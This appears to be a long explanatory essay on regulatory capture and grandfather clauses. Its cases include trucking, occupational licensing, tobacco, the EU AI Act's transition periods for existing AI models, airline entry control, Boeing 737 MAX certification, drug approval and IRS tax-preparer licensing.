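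Some truck owners did not foresee what the certificates would be worth. Edwin Johnson, then governor of Colorado, was losing money on his trucks and sold them without seeking grandfather rights. He later praised the act for bringing order to the business.

In his 1971 article, Stigler observed that the number of federally licensed common carriers had declined steadily while the freight they hauled had grown immensely. Applicants still filed more than 5,000 requests a year for new certificates.

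A grandfather clause can start such a decline even though it lets everyone in at first. Suppose 20,000 carriers receive certificates and 3% of them close or merge each year. If officials admit nobody new, about 10,900 remain after 20 years. If freight has doubled by then, the average survivor carries nearly four times as much as before.

The number of licensed trucking companies more than doubled in the decade after Congress relaxed control of entry in 1980. That would be surprising if large companies had replaced small ones without the Commission's help, simply because small companies could no longer compete. The survivors also benefited from an antitrust exemption, described by GAO in 1978, that let regulated truckers set their rates together through bureaus.

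The test of public need kept out most of the truckers who were excluded, and without the grandfather clause it would have left even fewer in business. The clause determined which companies the law protected, and it gave thousands of existing companies a reason to accept the law.

### Practitioners who never took the exam

The gain to existing members is easier to measure in the licensed occupations. In *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, Han and Kleiner studied occupations that every state now licenses. They had no unlicensed states left to compare, so they looked at how long each state's licensing law had been in force, which for the same trade could be decades in one state and only a few years in another.

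The published version covers fifteen occupations over 75 years. Han and Kleiner found that wages rose with the age of the licensing law, though not in a straight line, and that licensing raised the wages of grandfathered workers by almost 5%. People in occupations with older laws also worked longer hours, but somewhat fewer people participated in the labor market. The results varied by occupation.

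For someone earning $50,000, 5% is $2,500 a year. Over the last 20 years of a career, that is worth about $31,000 on the day the law passes, if future income is discounted at 5% a year. The grandfathered worker gets this without taking a course, and so has a good reason to pay dues to an association that lobbies for the law.

The gradual effect makes sense because everyone already in the trade stays when a state starts licensing. Competition falls only as people retire and fewer newcomers replace them. Han and Kleiner note that states also tend to raise the requirements for newcomers over time. An economist who measured wages a year after the law passed might therefore find little effect.

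Grandfathered workers' training did not change, so better training can't explain their raise. This makes the 5% a better measure of rent than the 15% that Kleiner and Soltas estimated for licensing in general, which could partly reflect better training. The 5% is still imperfect because customers may trust the whole trade more once it is licensed, and grandfathered workers may benefit from that. They are also older on average than newcomers, and those who stay in the trade may be the ones who were good at it.

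### Tobacco and the February 2007 cutoff

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the bill and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's leading brand.

The law exempted products that were on the American market on February 15, 2007. The maker of a newer product had to show either that selling it was appropriate for the protection of public health or that the product was substantially equivalent to an older one. Companies that launched products between the cutoff and March 2011 could keep selling them while the FDA reviewed their claims of equivalence, if they applied in time.

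The date has an innocent explanation. The bill's sponsors introduced it in Congress that day, and a later cutoff would have encouraged companies to rush out new products before the law took effect. But no such reason required the exemption to be permanent. No cigarette could have been shown to be good for public health, yet the exemption let established brands stay on sale indefinitely without meeting that test.

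The cutoff became more important in 2016, when the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes. Hardly any e-cigarettes had been on sale in the United States in February 2007, so their makers had to seek authorization for nearly all of them. Marlboro cigarettes needed none, although most health authorities consider cigarettes more dangerous. Philip Morris probably didn't plan this in 2007, when few Americans had heard of e-cigarettes, but a fixed cutoff favors products already on sale.

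*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* examines internal documents, released through litigation, which show that Philip Morris had been thinking about regulation for years. In 1999, while the tobacco companies were still fighting in court over whether the FDA could regulate them at all, an internal Philip Morris presentation on the prospects for regulation around the world suggested it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, such as which components of smoke mattered. When the Institute of Medicine began a study of reduced-harm products for the FDA, Philip Morris's regulatory and scientific staff worked with lawyers and consultants on ways to get involved.

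The presentation shows that Philip Morris was preparing for regulation while publicly resisting it, and that it wanted a part in the science officials would use to judge new products. This is useful evidence of the company's general strategy, but the presentation predates the cutoff by nearly eight years, so it doesn't show why the company supported this particular law or who wanted the exemption for existing products.

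*Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique published in 2009, identifies the industry's gains in other parts of the law. The law barred states and cities from setting their own product standards, except on fire safety, where the states had made progress while the industry blocked federal action. It also required the FDA to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it might create demand for contraband. Those requirements would give companies grounds to challenge rules they disliked. These clauses would help Philip Morris even if it never had another competitor. They are closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which the industry weakens the rules, than to a barrier to entry.

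### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without getting permission first, but it requires documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 111 gives models and systems already on the market either more time to comply or an exemption.

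No amendment changed those terms in 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed some of them but not the dates for general-purpose models. The table follows the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* and takes the new starting dates from the regulation.

| Already on the market | Old cutoff | Cutoff now | What the law gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
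| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | None | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
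| Parts of the EU's own large IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | Until 31 December 2030 to comply |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The exemption for systems intended for private customers has no end date.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The delay helps newcomers too, since no company can easily build to a standard that does not exist. But the amendment also postponed the cutoff for the exemption, which gives companies 16 to 24 more months to launch products that qualify.

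The European Union also made clear that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the units already sold. Suppose a company sells its first copy of a program for screening job applicants in November 2027, and a rival launches a similar one in January 2028. The first company can keep selling unchanged copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, while the rival has to meet them from the start. The first company therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid any improvement that counts as a significant change.

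The exemption is much like the one for cigarettes. Its value depends on how long customers will buy an unchanged product, and software usually becomes outdated faster than cigarettes do. The exemption could still be valuable for years for something like a medical device, which hospitals may use for a decade.

### Exemptions for models that companies soon replace

The two-year transition for general-purpose models looks generous to the companies that were already selling them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* pointed out that it covered GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and warned that developers might label new versions as updates to extend it.

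The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run (the initial training that gives a model its general abilities) as one model, including versions released later. The transition period therefore covers those later versions too. A developer could keep improving a model released before August 2025 and take on no extra obligations until August 2027. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

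The largest developers don't seem to have relied on this exemption much. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff. Google's Gemini 3 followed in November and Mistral's third series in December. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) treats all three as new models with immediate obligations, which means that OpenAI's best model was exempt for less than a week after the rules began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5, which reached the EU market on 23 April 2026, is not a modification of an earlier model, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says the same of GPT-5.2.

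The exemption still has some value, because customers who have built products on an older model may keep using it for years. Its developer also gets easier terms when the transition ends. The European Commission does not require retraining where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, and under its *General FAQ*, the summary of an older model's training data can have gaps if the developer explains them.

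Late enforcement probably mattered more than the transition period. New models had legal obligations from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. In December 2025 Open Future found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of their training data, far short of the official template. OpenAI dated its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the last three days of July 2026. Developers of new models therefore also had a year without the risk of fines, so the legal advantage of an old model lasts at most from August 2026 to August 2027.

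Compliance was patchy even after enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, excludes models with the 2027 deadline from its count of missing summaries. AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. A company that complies on time may lose more to competitors that ignore the law than to those whose older models have the later deadline.

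The Commission also promised "particular consideration" to developers that had not released a model in the most heavily regulated class before August 2025, so that they could reach the market in time. This is the reverse of a grandfather clause because it helps newcomers, but it is only a promise of leniency, while the incumbents' extra two years are in the law.

People worried about capture have more reason to watch the EU's code of practice than the transition dates. The code may have a longer-lasting effect, because a company's way of working can outlast many models. Developers can sign the code to show how they comply. Those that don't sign have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and the guidelines say they may face more requests for information and access. If the code closely followed the large developers' existing methods, it would favor them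 without any exemption. There is some evidence so far that it doesn't. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed by December 2025 but, according to Open Future, were still not publishing the data summaries they had committed to.

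## Safety certification compared with control of entry: aviation's two regimes

American planes and pilots have needed federal safety certificates since the 1920s. Airlines also had to satisfy the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed their service. Congress phased out that test after 1978 but kept the safety certificates.

### What the industry asked for in 1926

Federal law in the early 1920s let anyone build a plane, fly it and sell tickets. Many people feared chaos in the skies. Businesses with an interest in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies planes and pilots today. Kennedy, writing for History.com, adds that the industry hoped safety rules would attract passengers. Passengers, and presumably investors and insurers, could not easily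 tell a sound plane from a dangerous one. A crash by one careless operator could also scare away everyone's customers, so careful operators had a reason to want rules for the others.

In late 1925 a board appointed by President Coolidge and led by the banker Dwight Morrow recommended that the federal government inspect aircraft and license pilots, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. Downs argues in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the act set the course federal aviation regulation still follows.

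The act required the secretary of commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and their major components, investigate accidents, lay out airways, and run navigation aids. The FAA lists these duties in its account of its origins, and none of them involved deciding how many pilots or airlines the country needed.

The secretary was Herbert Hoover, and Congress passed the Radio Act nine months later. A broadcaster's license was worth far more than a pilot's license. According to the FAA, Orville Wright turned down a pilot's license because he no longer flew and did not think he needed one to show that he had been the first man to fly. He could not have sold the license, whereas a radio channel could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

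Airlines in 1926 had few customers, so they probably had more to gain from reassuring the public than from shutting out rivals. Taxpayers also paid for the navigation aids, so the law could benefit airlines without excluding competent competitors. By 1938 the airlines had routes and mail contracts to defend, and they asked for control of entry. Their earlier request for safety rules may have been sincere, but it was no guide to what they would want later.

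### New airlines and accident rates after 1978

After the Board's control of entry ended, 19 new jet airlines entered the market between 1979 and 1986, all of them subject to safety certification. Most did not last. Continental absorbed People Express and New York Air, and US Airways absorbed PSA, the California airline whose low fares had embarrassed the Board. Still, the new airlines' entry shows that the test of need had kept out many companies that could pass a safety test.

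Flying also became safer. Commercial airlines had 387 accidents between 1968 and 1978, which killed 1,955 people. Between 1979 and 1989 they had 237 accidents and 1,139 deaths, despite making more flights. The accident rate fell from 6.5 to 3.5 per million departures.

Barnett and Higgins (1989) estimated a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight at one in 2.5 million for 1971–78 and one in 7.4 million for 1979–86. At the earlier rate, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 6,800 years before dying in a crash, compared with about 20,000 years at the later rate.

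Deregulation does not deserve the credit for the lower accident rates after 1978. Rates had been falling for decades, and most of the improvement in jet safety came in the 1960s and 1970s, when the technology was changing fastest. The 1968–78 average includes the more dangerous early years, so the next eleven years would have looked safer even if deregulation had made no difference.

Safety regulation also changed during the period compared, when the government tightened the rules for small commuter airlines in 1978. Commuters took over many routes that larger airlines dropped, and they were replacing piston engines with turboprops. As a group they had worse safety records than larger airlines, but those that took over dropped routes ended up with records similar to those of the airlines they replaced. If the government had ended control of entry without tightening the safety rules, the results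 might have been worse.

Comparing new airlines with established ones avoids some of these problems, because both flew in the same years. Barnett and Higgins thought the risk of death would have fallen further without the new jet airlines. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler also found a higher average accident rate among new entrants between 1982 and 1985, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, quotes their finding that the new airlines were, if anything, spending more of their resources on maintenance than the large established ones.

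There were too few crashes to show whether the new airlines were as safe as the established ones. Suppose every airline has a fatal crash once in 5 million flights, and the new airlines make 2 million flights in total. They can expect 0.4 crashes. There is about a 67% chance that they have none and look perfectly safe. If they have one, they look two and a half times as dangerous as they are. Some of the new airlines had also flown for years as charter airlines or within a single state before they entered the interstate market.

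Many people worried, before and after 1978, that competition would force airlines to spend less on safety. Two studies of the regulated years, one by Graham and Bowes and one by Golbe, found little evidence that less profitable airlines were less safe. That evidence is indirect, since the Board gave even struggling airlines some protection from competition. The research as a whole gives no good reason to think that passengers needed the Board's control of entry to keep them safe. It offers much less evidence about what would have happened if Congress had also abolished safety certification.

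### How a safety test can favor incumbents

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for a new design. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for AI models, describes the steps. The company discusses its design with the FAA and submits an application. The two then agree on ground and flight tests to show whether the plane meets federal standards. If the FAA is satisfied with the results, it issues a type certificate, and the company can build and sell planes of that design. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

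As with AI audits, the fixed cost of the tests burdens small companies most. If certifying a design costs $1 billion, a company that sells 5,000 planes pays $200,000 a plane, while one that sells 200 pays $5 million. In 2011 Lion Air ordered 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. At that price, certification would cost the large company 0.2% of its revenue and the small one 5%. The rules have also become much longer. *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011) put them at 460 sections and 3,600 pages.

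Standards can also favor existing designs. A company that modifies an approved plane can apply for an amended type certificate, and the review then focuses on the changes. This is sensible for a new seat or radio, because retesting an unchanged wing would reveal little. But it can also exempt parts of an old design from rules that a newcomer's plane has to meet, much as a grandfather clause would, while letting the company keep improving the product.

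The FAA also depends on the companies' expertise, because the engineers who designed a plane know it better than any official. In Carpenter's 2004 model, even a neutral regulator may approve a familiar firm's product sooner. For more than 50 years the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf, as other countries also do. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

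### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes showed how badly this arrangement could fail. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

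Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in certain conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights that sensor failed, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.

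The danger got through certification in several steps:

1. Boeing applied for an amended certificate. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967.
2. In 2013 people at Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.
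3. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, so the software got less attention from the FAA.
4. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The law did not require Boeing to tell the FAA about the test, and it didn't.
5. In 2016 another of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. He did not pass them on to the FAA.

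The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. It originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). An international review found that the FAA office responsible for Boeing had 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 company representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA already knew about their conflict of interest. Its December 2015 settlement of a group of enforcement cases with Boeing required, among other things, that the two most senior people in the company's certification unit stop advocating for Boeing. Boeing initially paid $12 million, about 0.015% of its gross profits over the period when most of the violations took place.

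A committee appointed by the secretary of transportation found less fault with the process. The experts it interviewed all said that an application for a completely new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or produced a safer plane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had spared the plane many newer safety rules, including some on cockpit alerts. The engineer was objecting to which rules applied, and closer scrutiny under the old rules would not have resolved that objection. The experts may still be right that the same officials would have examined MCAS in the same way. The committee did want officials to pay more attention to how a series of changes affects the crew.

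### Whether Boeing had captured the FAA

The House investigators blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's test, they had a better case than most people who make the charge, because the public interest in preventing crashes is unusually clear and there is evidence that the FAA put Boeing's interests first. FAA managers sided with the company against their own technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on Boeing's 787.

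The industry had also worked for more delegation. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on certification problems. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee led the committee that drew up recommendations, and the FAA responded with plans that included expanding delegation.

A company that controlled its regulator would have little reason to hide things from it, but Boeing hid a good deal from the FAA. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA also had a limited staff, and planes were getting more complicated, so it might have delegated more work even without lobbying. Deception and a shortage of engineers could explain much of what went wrong, but they don't explain why managers overruled engineers who had already found a problem.

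Whatever the cause, American airlines had an excellent safety record between 2010 and 2018. They made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period. That record makes it hard to argue that certification had become worthless or that delegation always ends in disaster. But it excludes the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights, because both airlines were foreign.

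### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the plane. Congress passed a bipartisan law after the House investigation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

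The old habits continued at first. Staff working for the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman found that Boeing had improperly influenced the simulator tests the FAA was running to decide whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. In a February 2021 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (described in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

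Attention then moved from how Boeing designed its planes to how well it built them. In 2022 the FAA stopped Boeing from certifying finished 787s because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair, and the FAA limited MAX production. That September the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that Boeing let some production workers inspect their own work, a practice the FAA acknowledged looked like an inherent conflict of interest. A month later the inspector general's report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), called the FAA's methods for finding and fixing Boeing's production problems "not effective."

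The FAA has since returned much of the work to Boeing. From September 2025, the company and the agency alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) judged that their findings were comparable, and from July 20, 2026 it let Boeing certify all of them again. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the monthly limit on MAX production had by then risen from 38 planes to 47.

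Alternating weeks was a good way to test the company's inspectors, although they knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own. But it tested only the final check on each plane. MCAS was a flaw in the design, so even a perfect inspector at the end of the production line could have passed a MAX built exactly to plan. The comparison therefore gives little assurance about how much design work the FAA can safely delegate. In November 2026 the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as the German site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

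### Two kinds of capture, two remedies

The Civil Aeronautics Board approved too few airlines, while the FAA approved the 737 MAX when it should have required changes to the design. These are opposite failures, and fixing one can make the other worse. Abolishing the Board's test of need brought in new airlines and lowered fares, but abolishing aircraft certification after the MAX crashes would have removed the only official check on the next design. Much stricter certification might catch more faults, but the added expense would also make it harder for anyone to compete with Boeing and Airbus.

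A certification system can also be too lenient with an incumbent and still help to keep out its competitors. The amended certificate let Boeing keep selling a plane based on a 1967 design without meeting every modern rule, while a new manufacturer with a new design would have had to meet them all.

| | Economic entry license | Safety certification |
|---|---|---|
| Test applied | Whether the market needs another supplier | Whether the product, staff or operation meets a standard |
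| Who stays out | Competent newcomers | Unsafe applicants, but also safe ones that cannot afford the tests or whose designs do not fit the rules |
| Typical harm from capture | High prices and few rivals | Lax standards, and sometimes few rivals as well |
| Sign to look for | Officials keep refusing qualified applicants while demand grows | Companies check their own work, managers overrule technical staff, or old designs escape new rules |
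| Remedy | Abolish the test of need | Keep the test, hire enough independent experts, make companies disclose test results, and set a date for old designs to meet new rules |

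## Industries that resisted regulation, or asked for it and did not gain

Critics of AI licensing cite radio, airlines and meatpacking because those industries welcomed a federal law and then seemed to benefit from it. Cases chosen this way can show that capture happens and how it works, but not how often a request for regulation ends in capture, because requests that came to nothing rarely become famous.

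Suppose industries have asked for regulation 100 times, and 20 of the requests ended in capture. Historians write about 12 of those 20, but only 4 of the other 80. Someone who reads all 16 histories will find capture in 75% of them, although the true rate is 20%. Stigler's article doesn't supply the actual rate either, since, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, he offered no evidence that capture happened with any regularity.

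We would also need to know what happened to industries that fought regulation. If they ended up with protection as often as the industries that asked for it, a request would tell us nothing about the outcome. There are four possible combinations, and each has at least one documented case:

| | Incumbents gained | Incumbents did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked for regulation** | Large broadcasters, Radio Act of 1927 | Large tax preparation firms, federal licensing rules of 2011 |
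| **Resisted regulation** | Large drug companies, drug amendments of 1962 | Carmakers, auto safety act of 1966 |

These cases were also chosen to fit, so the table shows that all four outcomes occur but not how common each one is.

### Carmakers and the safety act of 1966

Until the mid-1960s, American carmakers largely decided for themselves how safe their cars should be. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in their designs. General Motors had private detectives look into his personal life, and in March 1966 its president apologized before a Senate subcommittee.

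The manufacturers first offered to improve safety voluntarily. When they saw that Congress would act anyway, they tried to soften the bill and succeeded in keeping criminal penalties out of it. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed both houses that summer without a vote against it. It let federal officials set minimum safety standards for new cars and made manufacturers notify owners of safety defects.

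Imported cars had to meet the same standards, so the act could have protected Detroit from foreign competition. It may have done so in a few cases, such as that of the British Mini, which left the American market when the first standards took effect. But imports grew from about 7% of American car sales in 1966 to more than a quarter in 1980, mainly because Japanese companies had small, economical cars to sell when gasoline became expensive. There is little sign that Detroit's carmakers gained from the act, though it is hard to say how much they lost because they passed some of the cost of the standards on to buyers.

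The public probably did gain. Deaths per mile driven fell by about 40% between 1966 and 1980, although the rate had been falling for decades. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks and canceled out the benefit. Later researchers have mostly found that this effect is smaller.

Other industries resisted regulation as the carmakers did. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman cites opposition to consumer protection laws in the Progressive Era, the New Deal's labor laws and the social regulation of the 1970s. He argues that companies resist because they spend years learning to deal with existing institutions, and a new regulator makes much of that knowledge worthless.

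### Drug companies and the amendments of 1962

The drug companies also lost their fight, but the largest may have benefited. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959, and the industry fought his bill, which would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors. In 1962, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. That October, Congress passed a version of the bill without the patent provisions.

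From 1938, companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a set time. After 1962, they also had to prove in controlled trials that the drug worked, and they had to wait for the FDA to approve it.

In a 1973 article, Peltzman used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced if the law had not changed. The actual number was less than half his prediction. If the law had made up for this by keeping useless drugs off the market, doctors should have valued the new drugs that did appear more highly than earlier ones, but he found little sign that they did. He estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

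One objection is that introductions of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and were already falling when the law passed, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which was slower to require proof that drugs worked. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law cut it by about half. That is still a large effect, but Peltzman's before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to the law.

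His measure of the benefit is weaker because it relies on doctors' prescriptions to show which drugs were worth having. Congress had required trials partly because doctors often could not tell.

Thomas compared the two countries again in 1990, separating large companies from small ones. He found that the American rules had harmed research severely at small companies but only moderately at large ones, whose extra sales from weaker competition more than made up for the harm. An economist who inferred the intentions behind the law from its effects, as Stigler recommended, would conclude that the large drug companies had wanted it.

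The FDA also had to apply the new test to drugs it had approved since 1938, so incumbents did not get a permanent exemption like the one cigarette makers later got. Upjohn fought in court to keep selling Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics, and lost in 1970.

### Tax preparers and *Loving v. IRS*

In most American states, anyone can charge to prepare a tax return. H&R Block, the largest company in the business, has long wanted the federal government to change this. Its chief executive told the Senate Finance Committee that about 60% of the country's 680,000 registered preparers had no professional credential (Cobb, 2014, *Statement of William C. Cobb*).

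The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reviewed the tax preparation trade in 2009. It invited a panel of "independent" preparers to testify, but three of the five panelists came from H&R Block or its competitor Jackson Hewitt, according to the list in *Last of Testimony* (2009), from the preparer's blog Wandering Tax Pro. All five supported regulation.

In 2011 the IRS issued rules that required tax preparers to pass an exam, pay annual fees and take at least 15 hours of classes a year. Lawyers and accountants did not have to take the exam. According to Cobb, H&R Block already required preparers it rehired to take 15 hours of classes a year. That part of the rule would therefore have cost the company little.

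Alban (2014), who represented preparers opposed to the rules, makes the fullest case for capture in *Testimony of Dan Alban*. He told the same committee that a former chief executive of H&R Block had overseen the drafting of the rules as a deputy commissioner of the IRS. Analysts at the bank UBS had predicted that the rules would help H&R Block by driving out small preparers and keeping new ones from starting. Others expected 10 to 20% of preparers to quit. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, also supported the rules, and H&R Block (2013) complained that such support was easy for a company the rules did not directly affect.

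Some of H&R Block's requests fit this reading. In 2010 it asked the IRS to let employers register their preparers as a group, which would save a chain much paperwork but not help a preparer who works alone. It also wanted the same standards to apply to unpaid preparers, whose free help competes with its own services. By 2014 it was asking Congress to exempt some experienced preparers from the exam. But each request also has an innocent explanation. Group registration would have been cheaper for the IRS as well, volunteers in the IRS's own program already took a test, and the exemption could have helped experienced independent preparers too.

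The evidence that regulation would benefit the public was also mixed. At the House Ways and Means Committee's *Hearing on New IRS Paid Tax Return Preparer Program* (2011), members heard that GAO had found mistakes in nearly all the returns it reviewed. Alban objects that GAO had visited only 19 preparers, all at large chains. At most, the sample showed that the companies asking for licensing made mistakes themselves. He adds that California, which already regulated preparers, had the third-highest error rate in the country two years in a row. Cobb's statement, however, cites a GAO study that concluded regulation in Oregon may have made returns more accurate.

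Three independent preparers sued, including 81-year-old Elmer Kilian, who prepared his neighbors' returns at his dining room table in Wisconsin. They won in 2013, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in February 2014. The opinion, Kavanaugh (2014), in *Sabina Loving, et al v. IRS, et al*, interpreted an 1884 law that let the Treasury regulate "representatives of persons" who practice before it. The court held that a preparer helps a taxpayer but does not represent him, because the preparer cannot make binding decisions on his behalf. The court also reasoned that filing a return is not a dispute in which anybody argues a case, and that the many specific penalties Congress had passed for preparers over the years would have been unnecessary if the IRS had already had such broad power.

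The court held that only Congress could authorize licensing, so H&R Block lost even though it had persuaded the regulator. The court allowed that licensing might be sensible policy, and its ruling did not depend on whether the rules favored the chains.

The large firms may have gained something from the parts of the program that survived, including the IRS's power to require preparers to register. By Alban's figures, the share of preparers who did 20 returns or fewer fell from 66% in 2004 to 58% in 2010, about 1.3 percentage points a year, and then to 46% in 2012, or 6 points a year. Alban blames regulation, and he may be partly right, but hardly anyone can have left for failing the exam, because preparers had until the end of 2013 to pass it. Registration and a new requirement to file electronically are likelier causes, along with whatever had been reducing the share before 2010.

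H&R Block kept asking for regulation, and in Pickering's *H&R Block backs IRS announcement of voluntary certification for tax preparers*, it supported a voluntary program until Congress could make standards compulsory. Twelve years after the ruling, GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) found that most paid preparers still faced no testing or education requirements. GAO, which has no commercial interest in the outcome, has also recommended that Congress let the IRS set standards for all paid preparers.

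The request may still succeed in part. A Senate bill would require continuing education for unlicensed preparers (Cohn, *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill*, 2026). The Senate passed the package without objection on September 30, 2026 (Erb, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*, 2026). On November 10, business groups were still urging the House to pass it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act*, 2026).

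### Other reasons to support a rule

A company may want one federal rule in place of many state ones. Four states regulated tax preparers by 2014, and Cobb warned against a "fifty state strategy" in a statement. If someone lives in New Jersey and works in New York, for example, their New Jersey preparer might have to meet New York's standards. Cobb presented this as a problem for customers, but it is also a problem for a company with offices in all fifty states. Kilian, in Wisconsin, had much less to gain from uniform rules. A national company can therefore benefit more from a federal law than its small competitors do, even if the law excludes nobody.

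Companies also support weak rules to head off stricter ones. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would require cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. The tobacco companies turned to Congress, which passed a labeling law in 1965 with their support. The law required packs to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but for several years it barred the Commission from requiring any warning in advertisements.

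Finally, a company may want to restore customers' trust in its industry. By 2014 the Justice Department had gone to court against several tax preparation chains, including one with hundreds of offices in 34 states. News of such cases can lose honest chains customers too, and H&R Block argued in 2013 that federal standards strengthened "the industry's credibility, reliability and integrity". The accountants' professional body similarly supported the 2026 bill because it said the bill would reinforce trust in the profession, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Supports Taxpayer Assistance Legislation*. The NATP (2026), an association of tax professionals, supports compulsory continuing education. The chains were not alone in asking for rules in the IRS's 2009 review, as Cobb's statement lists both of these bodies among the supporters of minimum standards.

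When a company asks for regulation, and on what terms, can help to tell these motives apart. One that mainly wants uniformity should lose interest if the federal law lets states add their own requirements. One trying to head off something worse will usually wait until that threat appears, as the tobacco companies did. A company worried about trust has reason to ask after a scandal, and should not mind if competitors pass the test. But H&R Block could have had all of these motives and also been pleased to see small preparers quit.

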